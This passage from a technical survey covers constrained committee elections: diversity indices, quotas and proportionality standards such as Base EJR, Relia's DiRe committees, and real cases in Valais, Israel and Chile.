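Finding the best committee is again NP-hard in general, even under SNTV with disjoint groups. With disjoint groups, it becomes easy if the comparisons form a tree. For example, group A may have to match both B and C. But if A and B both have to match C, then A and B must also be compared with each other.

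Ianovski also extends constraints to rules that rank candidates without scoring committees, including the single transferable vote, where the ranking is the order in which candidates are elected and eliminated. The organisers then need a way to compare committees. If the ranking is a, b, c, d and the constraints allow only {a, d} and {b, c}, comparing the best members first favours {a, d}, while comparing the worst members first favours {b, c}.

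### Four ways to measure diversity

Ianovski notes that research on constraints usually takes them as given, although organisers presumably set them with some goal in mind. Böhm and colleagues maximise that goal directly. They measure a committee's diversity with an index. Most of the indices they use come from ecology, where they describe the mix of species in a habitat. Each candidate has one label, such as a field of research, and pᵢ is the share of committee members with label i.

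- **Richness** is the number of labels on the committee.
- **The Simpson index** is −Σ pᵢ². Without the minus sign, it is the probability that two random draws from the committee give the same label.
- **The Shannon index** is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It measures how hard it is to predict the label of a randomly chosen member.
- **The lexicographic counting index**, which is new, first compares how many labels appear at least once. If two committees tie, it compares how many appear at least twice, and so on.

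Böhm and colleagues express the last index as a single number by giving each count a much larger weight than the next. With ten seats and three labels, they multiply the number of labels that appear at least once by 4¹⁰, the number that appear at least twice by 4⁹, and so on.

Suppose three committees of ten divide their seats among three labels as follows. A higher value means more diversity.

| Split | Richness | Simpson | Shannon | Lexicographic |
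|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3-3 | 3 | −0.34 | 1.09 | 4,145,152 |
| 8-1-1 | 3 | −0.66 | 0.64 | 3,495,232 |
| 5-5-0 | 2 | −0.50 | 0.69 | 2,793,472 |

For 8-1-1, the Simpson index is −(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = −0.66. For 5-5-0, it is −(0.5² + 0.5²) = −0.50.

No index ranks 8-1-1 or 5-5-0 above 4-3-3. Richness and the lexicographic index rank 8-1-1 above 5-5-0 because all three labels have a seat, while Simpson and Shannon rank 5-5-0 higher because its seats are more evenly divided. If the labels were three ethnic communities, choosing an index would mean deciding whether it is worse for one community to have no seat or for one to hold eight of the ten.

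The choice of index matters less on small committees. With up to five seats, all the indices except richness rank committees in the same order. At six seats, Simpson gives 4-1-1 and 3-3-0 the same value, while Shannon and the lexicographic index rank 4-1-1 higher. Those two produce the same order up to seven seats.

The Simpson index also works as a system of bonus points. For ten seats, it ranks committees exactly as if the first member with a given label earned 19 points, the second 17, the third 15, and so on. A 4-3-3 split earns 166 points, 5-5-0 earns 150 and 8-1-1 earns 134. Unlike an ordinary bonus, this one shrinks with each member added from a group, so it stops favoring a group that is already well represented.

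The lexicographic index is the easiest to explain to voters. To justify 8-1-1 over 5-5-0, the organisers only need to say that it includes three labels instead of two. A comparison using the Simpson or Shannon index can depend on almost all the counts.

### How much diversity a lower score buys

Maximising a diversity index alone would ignore the ballots, so Böhm and colleagues add a limit on the loss of support. In one version, the committee must keep a certain percentage of the best possible score. Suppose four seats are open, the men have 100, 95, 90 and 85 approvals, and the women have 80, 60 and 40. The four men have the highest score, 370. If the committee must keep 95 percent of that, or 351.5, it can include one woman, for a score of 365. If it must keep 90 percent, or 333, it can include two, for a score of 335. The organisers choose the highest price of diversity they will accept,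 which is 1/0.9 or about 1.11 for the 90 percent limit, and the ballots determine how much balance is possible within it.

In the other version, every voter must have at least a certain number of approved members on the committee. One option is to let each voter lose at most one approved member compared with the ordinary rule. This spreads the loss more evenly than a limit on the total score, which could take several members from the same voters. But a voter who had only one approved member can still end up with none.

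The first version has a fast algorithm for approval voting with all four indices, but is NP-hard for PAV and Chamberlin–Courant. The second version is NP-hard in general.

Böhm and colleagues tested both versions on 687 elections with ten seats. The table shows the average diversity of the committees under approval voting, as a percentage of the highest diversity possible in the same election.

| Share of best score required | Richness | Simpson | Shannon | Lexicographic |
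|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary rule) | 76 | 66 | 80 | 77 |
| 90% | 91 | 85 | 93 | 92 |
| 80% | 96 | 92 | 96 | 96 |
| 50% | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Giving up 10 percent of the score raised diversity, measured as a percentage of the optimum, by 12 to 19 points, depending on the index and the scoring rule. Giving up the next 10 percent added much less. In about 3 percent of the elections, even giving up half of the score did not bring diversity to the optimum.

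When each voter could lose at most one approved member, approval voting reached 78 to 88 percent of the optimum, slightly less than with a 10 percent loss of score. Using an index only to break ties made almost no difference, because approval voting produced ties in only about 5 percent of the elections.

The percentages are hard to compare across indices. With three labels and ten seats, a committee split 8-1-1 scores 100 percent of the maximum on richness, 84 percent on the lexicographic index and 59 percent on the Shannon index. A gain of 15 percentage points therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of seats.

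### Whether the result applies to people

Almost all the candidates in these experiments were projects. The data came mainly from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money. The labels were the projects' categories (such as urban greenery), their target groups (such as adults), or both combined. Böhm and colleagues left out the projects' costs. At most seven of the 687 elections had human candidates. These elections came from experiments with approval voting at the 2002 French presidential election, and each label combined a candidate's gender and political leaning.

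The finding that a small loss of score can greatly increase diversity may well hold for people, but these experiments on city projects are weak evidence for it. A resident who likes parks may also want a playground, so popular projects can come from many categories, whereas voters in a divided town may approve nobody from the other community. A city's list of projects is also a poor guide to how many candidates each group would have or how popular they would be.

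The model also allows each person only one label, although people have several attributes. Combining gender and ethnicity into a single label loses the information that two labels share a gender or an ethnicity. For example, all four indices give the same value to a committee of two white men and two Black men as to one of two white men and two Black women. The first committee has no women, while the second is balanced by both gender and ethnicity.

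The indices also treat all labels as equally important, whatever the size of the groups. With two groups and ten seats, the Simpson, Shannon and lexicographic indices are all highest at 5-5, even if one group makes up only 10 percent of the voters, so using them amounts to choosing parity as the target. Böhm and colleagues also try giving the labels different weights. In a weighted Simpson index, −Σ pᵢ²/ωᵢ, weights of 9 and 1 move the optimum to 9-1. But someone has to choose the weights, which is the same political question as choosing a quota.

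### An index or a quota

Böhm and colleagues argue that with many labels, quotas can reduce voters' satisfaction in ways that are hard to predict. A quota can also exclude a sensible compromise. Suppose ten seats need at least three members from each of three groups, but the third group has only two popular candidates. Each popular candidate has 100 approvals, and the rest have none. A 4-4-2 committee scores 1,000 but breaks the quota. The best committee that meets the quota scores 900, because it must include someone nobody approves. If the committee only had to keep 95 percent of the best score, any of the indices except richness would select a 4-4-2 committee.

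However, an index gives a group the least protection when its candidates are unpopular, which is often when the group needs it most. Suppose ten men have 100 approvals each and the women have 50 each. A ten-member committee that must keep 90 percent of the best score can include only two women. If the women have 10 approvals each, it can include only one. If voters undervalue women, limiting the lost score carries that error into the result. A quota of four women would guarantee women four seats in both cases.

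A quota is also easier to argue about. Anyone can understand "at least four women", count the winners and say that the number should be three or five. A Shannon index of 0.69 depends on a judgement about how to score absent groups and uneven group sizes, which few voters would notice. Organisers who use an index should therefore explain how it ranks a few typical committees, and fix both the index and the permitted loss before the vote. Otherwise, they could choose whichever formula elects the people they prefer.

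An index often works better than a quota when no group has a right to a particular number of places, as in a conference programme or a city's list of projects. A group that does have such a right needs a quota. A council could also combine the two by requiring at least two members from each community and finding the best score a committee can reach under that rule. It would then choose the most diverse committee among those that meet the rule and reach at least 95 percent of that score.

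## Constraints on candidates and fairness to groups of voters

A quota can guarantee an ethnic community two seats, but it doesn't determine which of its members fill them. Suppose 100 voters elect a council of five by approval voting, with three seats reserved for majority candidates and two for minority candidates. The 60 majority voters approve three majority candidates and two minority candidates, a and b. The 40 minority voters approve two other minority candidates, c and d. Since a and b have 60 approvals each and c and d have only 40, a and b win the minority seats. The minority's share of the council matches its share of the voters, but none of its 40 voters approves anyone on the council.

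Relia (2022) makes the same point about gender in *DiRe Committee*. A committee can include a woman without including a candidate whom female voters prefer, and the candidate they prefer need not be a woman.

In this town, switching the voting rule to PAV and keeping the same quotas would solve the problem. Candidates c and d would win the minority seats, because a council with them scores 170 points and one with a and b scores 137. In other elections, the quota itself prevents a solution.

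### When quotas and justified representation conflict

Suppose ten voters elect a committee of two, and at least one seat must go to a woman. Five voters approve only one man, and the other five approve only another man. Justified representation requires that in any group of n/k voters who approve a common candidate, at least one voter approves a committee member. Here n/k is five, so both men would have to win. The quota allows only one of them, so no admissible committee satisfies justified representation.

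The conflict arises because neither half approves any woman. Requiring one woman causes no conflict in the earlier election with three political camps, because some voters in each camp approve that camp's female candidate.

Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023), in *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, resolve the conflict by counting only claims that the constraints leave room for. Suppose v of the n voters want ℓ seats for candidates whom they all approve. The other voters can object by naming any set of t candidates that could be part of an admissible committee. The v voters deserve their ℓ seats if every such objection fails for at least one of two reasons:

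- Some ℓ candidates whom all v voters approve fit on an admissible committee together with the t candidates.
- The v voters are numerous enough to outweigh the objection, which means that v/n > ℓ/(t + ℓ).

Base extended justified representation, or Base EJR, then requires that at least one of the v voters approves at least ℓ committee members.

In the example, the first five voters claim one seat, and the other five object by naming the man they approve. The two men can't both win, and 5/10 is not greater than 1/2, so the objection stands. The other five voters' claim fails for the same reason. If six voters approved the first man and four the second, the first man would have to win, because 6/10 is greater than 1/2.

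Masařík and colleagues prove that some admissible committee always meets Base EJR, whatever the constraints are. The constraints can still reduce the number of seats a group of voters deserves. Suppose a committee must have exactly 10 women and 20 men, and 41 percent of the voters approve the same 11 men. These voters would deserve 11 of the 30 seats without the quotas, but they deserve only eight with them, which is about 41 percent of the men's seats. If they also approve the same four women, they deserve ten seats in total.

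Dividing the seats proportionally within each quota can still leave a sizable minority with no seats. Suppose each of ten regions has one seat, and 30 percent of the voters support the same party's candidate in every region. This minority is too small to claim any single seat, so a region-by-region standard would let the majority take all ten. Under Base EJR, the minority is entitled to three seats.

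### How strong a guarantee constraints allow

Base EJR can be too weak. In the election with ten voters, neither half has a valid claim, so even a committee of two women whom nobody approves would satisfy it.

Masařík and colleagues therefore propose a stronger version, in which the other voters can object only by naming people on the committee. If the two women are on it, the other voters can name at most those two and cannot name the second man. Since 5/10 is greater than 1/3, the first five voters have a valid claim and the committee fails. A committee of one man and one woman passes.

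The two versions can differ by several seats. Suppose a committee of 20 may have at most 14 men and at most 14 women. Half of the voters approve ten men, and the other half approve three other men and ten women. Base EJR guarantees the first half only seven seats, which is half of the 14 places open to men, even though the other voters approve only three men. Under the stronger version, the first half gets all ten of its candidates, and the other half can also have ten.

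For quotas on disjoint groups, electing the admissible committee with the highest PAV score satisfies the stronger version. The proof again works by replacing a weak member with a better-supported candidate. Quotas rule out some replacements, but these quotas form a matroid, so if removing several members would make room for a candidate, removing one of them is enough. The guarantee is stated for only one voter, but it implies that a group of voters who deserve ℓ seats approve an average of at least (ℓ − 1)/2 members each.

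When the constraints do not form a matroid, PAV can fail even Base EJR. Suppose two seats must go to one woman and one man, one of them junior and one senior, and there is one candidate for each combination of gender and seniority. Of 100 voters, 51 approve only the senior man, while 49 approve both the senior woman and the junior man. The only admissible committees are the senior man with the junior woman, which has a PAV score of 51, and the senior woman with the junior man, which has a score of 73.5. PAV elects the second pair, so a majority of the voters get no candidate they approve, although Base EJR entitles them to a seat because 51/100 is greater than 1/2. Masařík and colleagues prove that PAV fails in some election for every family of constraints that is not a matroid. They leave open whether some committee always meets the stronger version under such constraints.

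*Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* (Mavrov, Munagala and Shen, 2023) starts from a different standard, the core. A committee is in the core if no group of voters could use its proportional share of the seats to elect candidates who would make every member of the group better off. The core also protects groups of voters who don't all approve the same candidates.

Constraints can make this standard impossible to meet. Suppose a committee of nine may include at most three economists. The voters form three equal blocs, each of which approves three different economists and nobody else. Every permitted committee includes at most one of the economists approved by some bloc. That bloc can always complain that its share of three seats would be enough to elect all three of its economists. But electing them would leave the other two blocs with no candidates they approve.

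Mavrov and colleagues address this with a "restrained core". Before the dissatisfied voters choose, the other voters may keep their own proportional share of the current members. In the example, the other two blocs can keep six members, including all three economists. The dissatisfied bloc then has no economists left to add, so its complaint fails.

The restrained core has the opposite weakness. If the three economists all come from the first bloc's list, the other two blocs have no valid complaint either, although giving each bloc one economist would be fairer. In the same paper, Masařík and colleagues raise this objection to restrained EJR, a related standard. In their example, a committee needs 50 men and 50 women, and each half of the electorate supports 50 different men. Restrained EJR allows one half to get all 50 of its men and the other half none, whereas Base EJR gives each half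 25.

The restrained core can be empty even when the only constraint is a single maximum and voters cast approval ballots. An approximate version always exists, whatever the constraints. One way to find it is to choose the admissible committee with the highest total of ln(1 + uᵢ), where uᵢ is the number of committee members whom voter i approves. No set of voters can then give every voter i in the set at least e × (uᵢ + 1) approved candidates, where e is about 2.72. This guarantee is loose, because voters who approve no one on the committee have a complaint only if they could each get at least three approved candidates.

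### Scores and rankings

These results all assume approval ballots, or at least ballots that measure how much a voter likes each candidate, and other kinds of ballot need different rules.

Phragmén's sequential rule gives every voter virtual money at the same rate. Once a candidate's supporters together have enough to buy her a seat, they do so and their balances return to zero. Masařík and colleagues adapt the rule to constraints by removing any candidate who can no longer be added to the committee without violating them. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends the rule to ballots where voters give each candidate a numerical score. A voter may then save her money if a candidate she values more will soon be affordable. This extension matters because the most natural way to extend PAV to such ballots loses much of PAV's proportionality.

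With ranked ballots, producing a proportional ranking of all the candidates and then working down it, skipping anyone who would break a quota, can give a very disproportionate result. Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron (2026) show this in *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots*. Suppose ten regions have one seat each, and a Red and a Blue candidate stand in every region. Fifty-one percent of voters rank all the Reds above all the Blues, and 49 percent do the reverse. Both sides list the regions in the same order. A proportional ranking alternates between the parties, starting with the Red from region 1, then the Blue from region 1, the Red from region 2 and the Blue from region 2. The organisers elect the Red from region 1 and must skip the Blue because the seat is filled. The same happens in every other region, so the Reds win all ten seats.

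Kwacz and colleagues avoid this by applying the constraints while they choose the members. Their Solid Coalition Refinement rule is based on groups of voters who rank the same set of candidates above everyone else. Each group's size is divided by one more than the number of acceptable members it already has, and the group with the highest result gets the next seat. In the example, the Red voters start with 51 and the Blue voters with 49, so a Red wins first. The Red voters' result then falls to 25.5, and the next seat goes to a Blue from another region. Each party ends up with five seats. The rule guarantees proportionality, as Kwacz and colleagues define it, for every matroid constraint, but fails in some election for every other kind of constraint. It is also fast to compute if voters rank candidates without ties.

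### Minimums for groups of voters

Under these standards, voters form a group by voting alike, so the organisers don't need to know who they are. But a small minority may have no claim to representation. With two seats, for example, justified representation protects only groups of at least half the voters.

Relia's DiRe model, short for "diverse and representative", works with voter groups that the organisers name in advance, such as the residents of each state. The organisers first find the committee that each voter group g would elect on its own, W_g. A committee S is then admissible if

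|S ∩ Pᵢ| ≥ ℓᵢ for every group of candidates Pᵢ, and |S ∩ W_g| ≥ r_g for every voter group g.

The first condition is an ordinary minimum for candidates. The second requires the committee to include at least r_g of the voter group's own winners. Relia rejects maximums because they would create a quota system, which he considers undesirable.

His example has two men, c1 and c2, and two women, c3 and c4, standing for two seats.

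| Voters | Ranking, best first | Own winners |
|---|---|---|
| Three from California | c1, c2, c3, c4 | c1, c2 |
| One from Illinois | c4, c2, c3, c1 | c4, c2 |

Under k-Borda, candidates c1 to c4 have 9, 8, 4 and 3 points respectively, so the two men, c1 and c2, win with a total of 17. This committee includes Illinois's second choice, c2. If the committee must have one man and one woman, c1 and c3 win with 13. The quota therefore improves the committee's gender balance but leaves Illinois, the smaller state, with none of its winners on the committee.

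If each state must also have at least one of its own winners on the committee, the best score is 12. Relia names c2 and c3 as the winning committee, but c1 and c4 also score 12 and meet every requirement. The choice matters politically because c1 and c4 are the states' first choices, while c2 and c3 are the second and third choices of both states.

Illinois has only one of the four voters, so justified representation would not guarantee it anything. The extended version of *DiRe Committee* (Relia, 2021) also allows minimums proportional to the size of each voter group. A state with 30 percent of the voters would then get at least three of its own winners on a committee of ten.

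This protection requires organisers to know which voter group each ballot came from, so that they can work out W_g. That is easy for states or districts, which can count their ballots separately, but not for ethnicity or religion. Masařík and colleagues object that such methods require sensitive data and force organisers to decide in advance which characteristics matter. A voter group's winners may also represent only the majority within that group. If 60 percent of a state's voters share one set of favourites, a simple majority rule can fill the state's whole list with those candidates.

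### Finding a committee that meets both kinds of minimum

With a separable score, minimum quotas for candidates make the problem NP-hard only when there are three or more candidate attributes. Requirements for voter groups make it NP-hard with just one voter attribute, even if there are no quotas for candidates and each voter group needs only one of its winners on the committee. The voter groups in this case don't overlap, but their lists of winners can overlap in any way.

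The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to choose k points in a network so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. Each point becomes a candidate. Each line becomes a voter group whose winners include the two candidates at its ends and some filler candidates. Giving every voter group one of its winners then amounts to covering every line.

The problem is easier when there are few voter groups. Each list W_g is one more group of candidates with a minimum, so integer programming can handle the requirement without change.

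Relia instead developed a search in two stages. The first compares the minimums in pairs. For example, if a committee of six needs four women and four of California's winners, at least two members must be both. If only one woman is among California's winners, the search can stop immediately. This stage also discards candidates who could never be part of a solution. The second stage fills the committee one seat at a time. It starts with the requirement that has the fewest candidates per missing seat, tries the candidate who counts towards the most requirements, and backtracks when it gets stuck.

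Relia tested the search on simulated elections with 100 voters, 50 candidates and six seats, varying the number of attributes in some and how much the voters agreed in others. The search had not finished after 2,000 seconds in 18.9 percent of 525 instances, compared with 93.7 percent for a brute-force search. In 63 percent of the simulated instances, the first committee the search found, in less than two minutes, was the best one. However, organisers could only be sure of that once the search had finished, which took more than nine minutes on average for k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant. The 2022 paper reports no timed comparison with integer programming on the same elections.

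On real data, the search always finished within 102 seconds, and the constrained committees averaged 93 percent of the best unconstrained score. The candidates were United Nations resolutions and Eurovision songs rather than people. In one dataset, 193 countries voted on 81 resolutions from 2014, and the task was to choose 12. In the other, 26 countries ranked ten songs, and the task was to choose five. Ten songs allow only 252 committees, which a computer can check almost instantly. Relia also set the minimums at random, so the 93 percent is weak evidence of what a real council would lose.

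### Sharing the loss between voter groups

Even if every voter group gets its minimum, one group may lose more than another. *Fairly Allocating Utility in Constrained Multiwinner Elections* (Relia, 2022) illustrates this with an example in which ten voters from California and nine from Illinois elect four of eight candidates.

| Candidates | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | c1, c2 | c3, c4 |
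| Black | c5, c6 | c7, c8 |

All California voters rank the candidates c1, c2, c3, c4, c6, c5, c8, c7. All Illinois voters rank them c5, c6, c7, c8, c1, c2, c3, c4. The committee must have two women, two men, two white and two Black members, and two of each state's own four winners. The table compares three committees that meet these constraints. The middle columns show how many Borda points one voter from each state gives the whole committee.

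| Committee | Total score | California voter | Illinois voter | California's share | Illinois's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c3, c6, c8 | 286 | 16 | 14 | 12/13 | 10/13 |
| c1, c3, c5, c8 | 285 | 15 | 15 | 12/13 | 11/13 |
| c1, c3, c5, c7 | 284 | 14 | 16 | 12/13 | 12/13 |

The highest-scoring committee includes California's first choice but not Illinois's. Replacing c6 with c5 lowers the score by one point out of 286, gives each state its first choice and makes the two states' voters equally satisfied.

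Relia proposes three tests of whether a committee treats voter groups equally. Under the favourite test, every voter group's first choice must be on the committee. Under the utility test, all voter groups must give the committee the same number of points, as in the second row. The weighted test counts only the points a voter group gives to committee members who are among its own winners, and divides them by the most points it could give to as many candidates as it has guaranteed seats. Each state is guaranteed two seats here, so its points are divided by the 7 + 6 = 13 points it gives its top two candidates. The resulting ratios, shown in the last two columns, are equal only in the third row. The utility and weighted tests are both reasonable but select different committees, so organisers would have to choose between them before the vote.

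The tests come in three variants, depending on which voter groups they compare. The global variant compares all groups, even those defined by different attributes, such as women and Black voters. The localized variant compares only groups defined by the same attribute, such as women and men. The inter-sectional variant compares groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as Black women and white men.

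Relia takes the tests from research on dividing indivisible goods, such as the furniture in an inheritance. The voter groups correspond to the heirs and the candidates to the furniture. That research uses several standards, including envy-freeness (nobody would rather have someone else's share) and equitability (everyone values their own share equally). The analogy is imperfect because each piece of furniture goes to one heir, whereas a committee member serves every voter, so no voter group has a separate share that another could envy. Relia calls all three tests forms of envy-freeness, but the utility test is a form of equitability.

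Equality can also come from making the better-off voter group worse off without helping anyone else, so organisers should check how much the total score falls. Relia measured this using United Nations votes on 1,681 resolutions from 2000 to 2020, choosing 12 resolutions for each year and treating continents as the voter groups. On average, committees that passed the favourite test kept 88 percent of the best DiRe committee's score, those that passed the weighted test kept 94 percent, and those that passed the utility test kept only 48 percent. Exact equality was also hard to achieve in simulations, where at least 89 percent of voter groups failed the utility test. Allowing a small difference between groups would be more practical.

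Fairness to each attribute separately doesn't guarantee fairness to combinations of attributes. In the United Nations data, the results on economic development resolutions were fair to all the continents and to all the economic groups of countries, but not to the economically underdeveloped countries of Africa. Marginal quotas for candidates don't guarantee fairness to combinations either. Conversely, some simulated committees were unfair in the global comparison but fair in the inter-sectional one.

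Checking whether a qualifying committee can include every voter group's first choice is fast. The utility and weighted tests are NP-hard, so they are difficult in the worst case, as is the search for DiRe committees. For a small committee, a computer can compare all the possibilities.

### Diversity among the voters represented

A committee can also be "diverse" by representing many different groups of voters. Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, and their model has no information about the candidates' gender, ethnicity or other attributes. They call the voter groups that justified representation protects "cohesive". They aim to represent as many cohesive groups as possible, without giving the larger ones more seats.

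Justified representation requires only that at least one voter in each cohesive group approves a committee member. Under semi-strong justified representation, every voter in the group must approve a member, and under the strong version, the committee must include someone the whole group approves. Neither of these stronger conditions can always be met. Suppose 12 voters elect a committee of three, and each of four candidates has four supporters, at least one of whom approves nobody else. Each candidate's supporters are a third of the voters, which is enough to form a cohesive group, so representing all of them would take four seats.

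Chingoma and colleagues therefore try to represent as many cohesive groups as possible. For the strong version, a greedy algorithm represents at least 63 percent of the maximum number of groups. For the semi-strong version, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the maximum, assuming a widely used but unproven conjecture is true.

None of this leads to a balance of candidates. In the election with three political camps, the all-male committee satisfies even the strong version.

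Organisers who want both kinds of diversity can choose, from the committees that meet their quotas, one that gives the most voters a member they approve of. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) takes this approach and allows both minimums and maximums for disjoint groups of candidates.

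## Constraints in real elections

A few organisations have applied explicit constraints to elections with real candidates. They had to recruit enough people to stand, count the ballots under those rules and justify the result to those who lost.

### A Swiss primary in which voters chose the quotas

In March 2018, the Swiss canton of Valais voted to elect a 130-member assembly to rewrite its constitution. Appel Citoyen, a new citizens' movement, held primaries in eight districts to fill 96 places on its lists for that election. Evéquoz, Rochel and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure, called the Representation Pact, in *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections*. They write as insiders, since two of them were on the movement's board and later sat in the assembly.

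The Pact consists of two votes. In June 2018, anyone living in Valais, including foreigners, could register to vote online on three rules that the board had proposed. Of the 453 people who registered, 347 voted.

| Proposed rule | Yes (%) | No (%) | Blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of women and men | 74.9 | 19.6 | 5.5 |
| Minimums for three age groups | 76.9 | 17.6 | 5.5 |
| Minimums for regions within each district | 70.0 | 21.6 | 8.4 |

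With all three rules in force, 151 people came forward as candidates, 77 men and 74 women. In September, 1,308 of the 1,905 registered voters took part in the primaries. As under Bloc, voters could support as many candidates as their district had places, but they could also support fewer and didn't have to balance their own ballots. An integer program took less than a second to find the admissible list with the most votes for each district. The organisers rejected the randomised algorithms of Celis and colleagues because these could produce different winners from the same ballots.

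The 96 nominees, 48 women and 48 men, came from 40 of the 63 municipalities in the eight districts. Twenty-seven were aged 18 to 30, 54 were aged 31 to 65, and 15 were older.

The quotas had the largest effect in the district of Monthey, where 28 people stood for 17 places. The last column below shows who would have won on votes alone. It contains ranges because a woman and a man tied for 17th place.

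| Category | Places required | Candidates | Elected | Top 17 by votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | at least 5 | 14 | 8 | 9–10 |
| Region 2 | at least 4 | 7 | 4 | 4–5 |
| Region 3 | at least 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Region 4 | at least 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Men | exactly 8 | 16 | 8 | 7–8 |
| Women | exactly 9 | 12 | 9 | 9–10 |
| Aged 18–30 | at least 4 | 8 | 4 | 5–6 |
| Aged 31–65 | at least 7 | 16 | 9 | 9–10 |
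| Over 65 | at least 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The 13 candidates with the most votes won places. The other four places went to candidates with 49, 47, 45 and 27 votes, although five losing candidates had between 56 and 64. Two of these four winners were over 65, and the list had to include every candidate of that age to meet the age requirement. The list still lacked one woman and one man from region 3, so the last two places went to the woman and the man with the most votes there.

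The elected list had 1,440 votes and the top 17 had 1,507, so the price of diversity was 1.05. The gender quota alone did not raise it, because the top 17 would have met the quota if the man had won the tie.

The age quota caused most of the loss. According to Evéquoz and colleagues, the rule was that people over 65 should hold at least 10 percent of the places in each district, which would be two places in Monthey. However, the minimum published for Monthey before the first vote was four. With a minimum of two, the candidates with 64 and 58 votes would have replaced those with 47 and 27, and the loss would have fallen from 67 votes to 19.

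Exactly four people over 65 stood in Monthey, so the quotas guaranteed that all four would win, including one who received 27 votes. Across the eight districts, the quotas guaranteed 31 of the 96 places in this way, so voters could decide only the other 65. In four districts, the quotas didn't change the winners' total vote. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that quotas have little effect on that total, because nearly two thirds of the candidates were going to win whatever the rules were.

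In *Le Pacte de Représentation*, Rochel and Evéquoz (2019) discuss the main complaints. Some people objected to "quota winners" who had fewer votes than losing candidates. Others objected to the algorithm, and a local commentator wrote that a robot had chosen the candidates. Rochel and Evéquoz reply that some candidates also win with fewer votes than losing candidates in ordinary elections with districts or party lists. They add that the algorithm had no discretion, because it only looked for the best list under rules that people had already chosen.

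The movement published its source code and the anonymised ballots. Each ballot had a code known only to the voter, so she could check that her ballot was included. A public election would need a different safeguard, because such a code also lets a voter prove to someone else how she voted.

Evéquoz and colleagues found that losing candidates wanted an explanation in ordinary language, like the one above for Monthey, but warn that this won't always be possible. They recommend no more than about three quotas, preferably minimums that leave some seats free. Organisers should publish each candidate's categories before the vote so that people can correct mistakes, and decide in advance how to break ties.

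They also suggest that voters rank the quotas by importance, so that the organisers could drop the least important one if no committee can meet them all. The organisers need this fallback when voters decide on each quota in a separate yes-or-no vote, because majorities can approve three quotas that no committee can meet together.

One woman said she stood because the Pact gave women a real chance of a place. Nearly equal numbers of men and women stood, which is consistent with her account, but there was no similar primary without quotas for comparison.

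The quotas applied only to the lists, not to the general election in November 2018. Appel Citoyen won 16 of the assembly's 130 seats, and a balanced list doesn't guarantee balance among the few people elected from it. The Socialist Party of French-speaking Valais came close to gender balance without the Pact, with four women among its nine elected members, according to its statement on the results (PSVR, 2024).

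When a party's seats go to the top names on its list, a quota can apply to every possible number of winners. The constitution of Israel's Democratit party bars men from forming a majority of the first two, three, four or more places. Rosenfeld, Shapiro and Talmon (2022) study the party's 2020 primary in *Proportional Ranking in Primary Elections*. The candidates were 37 men and 22 women, and 4,507 voters could each approve up to ten of them. The party filled the places one by one with a sequential version of PAV, skipping any man who would have created a male majority. The quota did not change the first four places, and four is the fewest seats a party can win in the Israeli parliament. The party decided not to run in the 2021 election.

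### Parity and reserved seats in Chile

In May 2021, Chile elected a Constitutional Convention of 155 members to write a new constitution. Candidates for the general seats stood on lists in each district. UNDP's *Chile's Constitutional Convention* (2021) explains that every list had to start with a woman and alternate between women and men. A district with an even number of seats also had to elect equal numbers of women and men, and one with an odd number could elect one more of either.

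The count in each district had three steps:

1. The lists received seats in proportion to their votes under the D'Hondt method, which divides every list's votes by the same number and rounds down. The number is chosen so that the results add up to the number of seats.
2. The candidates with the most votes provisionally took their list's seats.
3. If there were too many women, the provisional female winner with the fewest votes gave up her seat to the man with the most votes among those without a seat in her party, or on her list if her party had no such man. The same rule applied in reverse if there were too many men. Officials repeated this until the district was balanced.

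Suppose three lists compete for four seats.

| List | Seats | Women's votes | Men's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9,000 and 6,000 | 5,000 |
| B | 1 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| C | 1 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The provisional winners are both women from list A, the woman from B and the man from C. The woman from B has the fewest votes of the three women, so the man from B takes her seat. Each list keeps the number of seats it won.

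The final convention had 78 men and 77 women. According to Reuters' *Chile's women shine in constitution vote* (2021), the electoral authority said the corrections gave seven seats to men who had won fewer votes than women, and five to women who had won fewer votes than men. On that count, the corrections moved a net two seats from women to men.

This doesn't mean that the parity rules as a whole held women back, because the rules for the lists had already put women at the top and ensured plenty of female candidates. In the 2021 parliamentary election, women won only 34 percent of the seats in the lower house, though that was a record. The two elections also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the rules.

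The convention also had 17 seats reserved for ten Indigenous peoples. The Loop's *In search of legitimacy* describes a longer and harder fight over these seats than over gender parity, and supporters got fewer seats than they had expected. Indigenous voters could fill the reserved seats on a separate ballot. This avoids the problem in the earlier example of a council of five, where majority voters decided which minority candidates won.

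In *Apportionment with Parity Constraints*, Mathieu and Verdugo (2021) analyse a formal version of the parity correction. They prove that it elects the set of representatives with the most votes among those that give each party its proportional share of seats and balance the genders. Such a set may not exist if too few women or men stand. In their example, two parties compete for 16 seats but have only seven men between them, so the required eight men can't be elected. Such a set always exists if every party has enough women, and enough men, to fill half of all the seats.

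A correction based on individual votes can also fall mostly on one party. Suppose party A wins six of ten seats and party B wins four. The provisional winners are four women and two men from A, and three women and one man from B. Two women must give up their seats to men. If the two with the fewest votes are both from B, B ends up with one woman and three men, while A keeps four women and two men.

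Mathieu and Verdugo propose a biproportional method that divides each party's seats between women and men according to the votes for each. It multiplies each party's votes by one number and each gender's votes by another, with the numbers chosen so that every party and both genders get the right number of seats.

| Party | Votes for women | Votes for men | Ideal seats for women | Ideal seats for men |
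|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| B | 250 | 150 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

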